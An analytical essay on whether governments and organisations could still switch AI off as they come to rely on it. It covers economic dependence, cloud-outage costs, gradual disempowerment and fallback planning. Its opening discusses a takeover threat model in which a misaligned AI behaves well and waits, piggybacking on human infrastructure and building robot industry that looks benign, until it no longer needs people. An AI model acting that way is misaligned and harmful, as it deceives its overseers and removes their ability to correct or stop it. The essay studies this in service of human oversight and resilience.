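Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI would need people only temporarily. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI can "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it has something better. It could run on existing computers and use existing robots to build better robot factories, or use existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. They point out that an AI would start with the industrial civilisation that people had to build from nothing.

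If they are right, an AI could behave well, let people keep the power on and wait, rather than either kill everyone immediately or leave people in charge for ever. AI Impacts' argument would then explain why the AI waited, but not give any reason to expect it to stay harmless.

Waiting would give people time to notice. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see an ordinary robot industry being built and attack it before it was finished. Until then the AI would depend on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from the grid. Such an industry would be hard to hide because it would be large and slow to build. Denain and Rivière calculated that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build them and at least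 as many to run them. Even the fastest new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, and most Western countries need two years or more. A laboratory developing tiny biological machines would be much easier to hide, if that route works at all.

But a misaligned AI might not need to hide the factories. Companies already want to automate mines, power plants and chip production for profit, and they would build the factories themselves. From the outside, a robot factory run by a misaligned AI would look the same as one run by an AI that did what its owners intended. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because in revolutions people can go from peace to open fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

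Cotra suggests that researchers map everything that goes into making and running AI, count how many people it needs at each stage, and track how fast that number falls. This is easier to measure than an AI's intentions, and it would show how much longer AI will need people, even if every system seemed to be behaving well. Acting on the results would mean telling companies to keep human workers in jobs that machines could do more cheaply.

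## Could society still switch AI off once it relies on it?

Keeping people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply also means that somebody could still do the work if the machines stopped. Emerson pointed out that dependence runs in both directions. Developers depend on hosts, customers and governments, but these also come to depend on AI. The more they depend on it, the more they lose by withdrawing what a developer needs.

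Hosts, customers and publishers could still cut off an AI developer, but the consequences might be more than they were willing to accept. That willingness is the fourth of the five conditions for leverage. A host that closes a developer's account also halts work at the shops, banks and hospitals that depend on that developer's models. A law firm that has let its junior staff go would have to hire and train new ones before cancelling its AI subscription. A newspaper that turns AI crawlers away may lose readers who find its articles through chatbots.

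When the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June, the model had been on sale for three days. Few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it by then, and customers could switch to other models. The government would have found it much harder to give the same order against a model that had run hospitals and payment systems for five years.

### How much already depends on AI

*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reported that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), which used an earlier estimate of 3.4 per cent, reported that business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 per cent, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent.

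Economists disagree about how much of the growth comes from AI, partly because the official accounts have no separate line for it.

| Period | Growth (annual rate) | Part due to AI, in percentage points | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three quarters of 2025 | 2.5% on average | 0.97 | St. Louis Fed |
| First three quarters of 2025 | 2.5% on average | 0.3 | An economist interviewed by Fortune |
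| First quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 0.73 | Federal Reserve Board economists |

The St. Louis figure comes from O'Trakoun's *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (2026), and the much lower figure for the same months comes from Fortune (2026). Imports may explain part of the difference, because a company that spends $1 million on foreign chips adds to American investment but not to American output. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that net imports of computers and parts took 0.45 percentage points off growth in the first quarter of 2026.

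The Federal Reserve Board estimates that growth that quarter would have been about 1.4 per cent without AI spending. The true loss would probably have been smaller, because some of the money and workers would have gone elsewhere. Rainey notes, for example, that data centres were squeezing out home building.

These figures measure how much the economy relies on building AI, not on using it. A ban on training larger models would hurt builders and chipmakers but leave every existing service running. An order to switch off a popular model would disrupt services that use it but leave builders and chipmakers unharmed. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes a common sequence for technologies of this kind, in which firms invest and adopt first, and measurable effects on productivity and jobs come later.

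Use is harder to measure. The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans and 37 per cent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. These figures don't distinguish someone who asks a chatbot for recipes from someone who can't do their job without one.

Surveys suggest that in 2024 essential services used AI widely but did not rely on it heavily. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 per cent of financial firms used AI. The firms rated only 16 per cent of their uses as highly important, and only 2 per cent involved fully autonomous decisions. The American Medical Association found that two-thirds of doctors used some form of AI, often for paperwork. Reliance has probably grown since then.

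### The financial cost of stopping

Even people who never use AI may have savings that depend on it. In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others.

The Bank of England says the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It puts their debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion, including some that don't appear on their balance sheets.

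If a government ordered a year's halt to frontier training, investors would expect less revenue from AI, which could make those commitments harder to pay for. Share prices would fall, and investors with losses might sell other assets, including government bonds, which would raise the government's borrowing costs. The Bank describes these steps as possible results of any severe shock to AI companies, and a deliberate halt would be such a shock.

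The financial system is still resilient enough that a government could risk switching AI off. The Bank found that recent swings in AI shares had spread little to other markets and that UK banks were resilient. But it also warned that financial firms increasingly share the same technologies and providers, and that recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents are to control. A regulator might therefore have more reason to want a model switched off just as doing so would cause more financial damage.

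### What a cloud failure costs

Amazon's cloud failure of 20 October 2025 shows roughly what happens when many organisations lose a shared service without warning. A fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases disrupted a large group of data centres in Virginia. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated that the outage affected about 70,000 organisations, more than 2,000 of them large, according to Insurance Business' *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M*.

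Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud services, estimated that the AWS outage cost American companies $500 million to $650 million. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) describes a severe phase of about 2 hours 36 minutes followed by 7.5 hours of patchier disruption, so the loss averaged roughly $50 million to $65 million an hour.

Thirty days at that rate would cost between $36 billion and $46 billion, but the daily loss would not stay constant. Customers who can't order something in the morning often order it in the evening, so a short failure mostly delays sales. In a long one, some customers leave for good and companies run out of cash. But companies would also have time to move to another host, which could limit their losses.

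Losses are hard to estimate even for a one-day outage. CyberCube put the insured losses from the AWS outage at between $38 million and $581 million (Claims Journal, 2025). Most affected customers could do little to protect themselves. Coyer and Alafriz (2025), in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, found that contracts and insurance offered little relief and that smaller firms lacked the bargaining power to get better terms.

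How quickly a service can be restored matters as much as how many people use it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which technicians had to repair by hand. According to Actuarial Review, Parametrix estimated American losses at more than $5 billion, around eight to ten times its estimate for the Amazon failure. A developer could quickly restore access to an AI service, but an overseer who switched off a dangerous model might not want it back.

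### Why institutions might stop needing people

So far the cost of withdrawal has been money and disruption. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a deeper change, in which people lose the power to decide on a withdrawal in the first place. They argue in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
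2. People keep them that way in two ways. They make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and they supply labour and thought that these systems can't do without.
3. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some incentives already reward harm to people, and AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that help it replace more.
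6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

A government, for example, needs taxes, so it has reason to keep its people healthy, educated and in work. It needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. It also needs officials, who can delay or leak an order they think is wrong. Even a dictator depends on such people. If AI systems generated most of the taxable income and did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less to lose by ignoring or weakening them.

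This could happen without a misaligned AI plotting to take over. Even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, companies and governments that insisted on human workers could lose ground to those that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why skills could disappear before AI is good enough to replace them, a process they call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years may decide not to train as a radiologist, and a hospital may stop paying for the training. Ten years later there are too few radiologists, so the hospital has to buy the AI whether or not it is better than a radiologist.

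Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would shift the problem to the state. People would depend on government payments instead of funding the government through their taxes, which would give it leverage over them. They think people could fail to stop the process even if they noticed it, because each step would bring real benefits and anyone who held back alone would fall behind.

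Governments are still far from this point. In 2024, taxes on individuals' income and wages supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue, and taxes on company profits about 11 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues give no date or probability for their scenario. To show whether it is happening, they propose tracking measures such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make.

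### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, comparing a country with very capable AI to one that depends on oil income. Many countries with great mineral wealth have stayed poor or badly governed, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A ruler who can sell oil abroad needs only a few workers and some guards, and gains little from building schools or letting people start businesses. Drago and Laine fear that whoever controls AI will have equally little reason to invest in people.

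They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first by no longer hiring junior staff, then by replacing managers, and finally executives. At each stage, the remaining senior staff might feel safe, but nobody would be gaining the experience to succeed them.

Oil affects countries differently. Norway was already a democracy with high taxes and strong courts when it found its large reserves in 1969, and it stayed a democracy. Political scientists also dispute the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil was linked to less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make countries more authoritarian. If Norway is a guide, the strength of a country's institutions before the new wealth arrives matters most.

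AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because an oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace them too. Drago and Laine therefore want technology that makes AI catastrophes less likely, AI tools that make ordinary people more productive instead of replacing them, and stronger democratic institutions. All three would be easier to get while governments and companies still need people's work.

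### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. They describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which people resist. People have often resisted in the past. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s.

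Jedlička thinks AI may provoke stronger resistance than those machines did. Many of the people whose jobs it threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Workers who expect AI to replace them may also strike or change their votes long before it does, much as customers who expect a bank to fail take out their money and so cause it to fail.

Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", a play on the "technological singularity", the point at which AI progress becomes explosive. In a social singularity, people who expect such progress react strongly enough to redirect or stop AI development. Jedlička also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way, because countries would react differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly.

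This is a good reason to doubt that people would gradually lose power without resisting, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that people could lose influence gradually for years before unrest broke out. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. That bloc could grow as more businesses come to rely on AI.

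Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with AI-run surveillance and police could predict and stop a revolt. If so, the timing of any resistance would matter a great deal. A general strike is powerful while the economy needs the strikers, but nearly useless once it doesn't. Some people are already resisting, as in the local votes against data centres in November 2026, though mostly for local reasons.

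### Why reliance may grow slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to expect more time. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may soon suggest many new drugs, but each one must still go through clinical trials that take years.

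Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides the process into four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners at first gained little from electricity because they only replaced their steam engines with electric motors. It took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, and to redesign factories and jobs to suit. Narayanan thinks this stage has hardly begun for AI, even in programming.

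Unreliability also slows the adoption of AI agents. An agent that gets 70 per cent of tasks right is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70 per cent, because a company can give it only those tasks. If it fails unpredictably on 30 per cent of attempts at any task, a person must check everything. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan expects many professionals to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

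Society will probably adopt AI most slowly where failure would do the most harm. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. If that holds for AI, hospitals and power grids will be able to manage without it for a long time.

AI that automates AI research is an important exception to their argument. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but don't assume it would lead to superintelligence. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. The team also sees a widening gap between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work. Narayanan adds that even a breakthrough in the laboratory would not remove obstacles such as clinical trials.

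Even if change is slow, AI becomes harder to switch off once organisations have reorganised around it. While an AI system replaces only one step in an old process, a company can put the old step back. A factory built around electric motors could not return to steam, because it no longer had the shafts and belts, or the people who knew how to run them. Organisations that have reorganised around AI would be in the same position. Narayanan's four stages suggest that switching AI off will stay feasible for years, and then become much harder in one industry after another.

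### Keeping withdrawal affordable

People can hand work to AI and still keep control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Each of these needs upkeep. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

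Which preparations help depends on what has to be switched off.

| Preparation | If one model goes | If one host goes | If all advanced AI goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract with a second AI supplier | Helps | Helps only if the second supplier uses another host | Useless |
| An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines | Helps, unless it is the model in question | Helps | Useless |
| Simpler software without advanced AI | Helps | Helps if it runs elsewhere | Helps |
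| Staff who can still do the work | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Having several AI suppliers makes it easier to act against any one of them. A government could withdraw a dangerous model if its users could move to another within a day. But developers often rent computing power from the same companies and buy the same chips, so two suppliers may fail at the same time. Switching suppliers also doesn't help if all frontier models share the same fault.

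Skills can fade quickly when people rely on AI. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused some of the fall. Regularly working without AI would be a simple precaution. The US Naval Academy took a similar one in 2015, when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

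A fallback that nobody has tested may not work. Staff may have lost their passwords, or the old software may turn out to need the service it is meant to replace. Netflix finds such weaknesses with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Since January 2025, the European Union has required banks and other financial firms to test their continuity plans and to have a way out of contracts with critical technology suppliers. A hospital or bank could run a similar test for AI by turning its models off for a day.

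### Thirty days without AI

A hypothetical example shows how much such preparations help. A health insurer receives 10,000 claims a day. AI settles 9,000 of them, and staff settle the 1,000 most difficult. Then a government orders the model offline for 30 days, and no other model is available.

Without a fallback, the insurer's staff keep settling their 1,000 claims a day while the insurer looks for temporary workers. After 15 days, the temporary workers settle another 2,000 a day. The insurer with a fallback loses the first day to confusion. From the second day, an older program settles 5,000 simple claims a day, and staff from other departments, who practise twice a year, settle 3,000.

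When the AI is running again, either insurer can settle 13,000 claims a day, 3,000 more than it receives. Each claim in the backlog costs the insurer $20 in extra handling and compensation, and costs patients and hospitals $100 in late fees and borrowing.

| | No fallback | With a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled in 30 days | 60,000 | 262,000 |
| Backlog on day 30 | 240,000 | 38,000 |
| Time to clear the backlog | 80 days | 13 days |
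| Cost to the insurer | $4.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Cost to patients and hospitals | $24 million | $3.8 million |

The fallback saves the insurer about $4 million in a shutdown. If it costs $2 million a year to maintain, it pays for itself only if shutdowns happen at least every two years. Few companies would expect that, so most would drop the fallback, and a competitor that kept one would have to charge more. If savings to patients and hospitals are included, the total is about $24 million, and the fallback is worth having even if a shutdown happens only once in 12 years. Regulators would probably have to require it, then, because most insurers wouldn't maintain it on their own.

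Fallbacks also affect whether a government would be willing to switch a model off. If 1,000 organisations of this kind relied on the model, a 30-day order would cost them and their customers about $29 billion without fallbacks and $4.6 billion with them. A government willing to accept up to $10 billion of disruption to stop a dangerous model could issue the order only if the organisations already had fallbacks.
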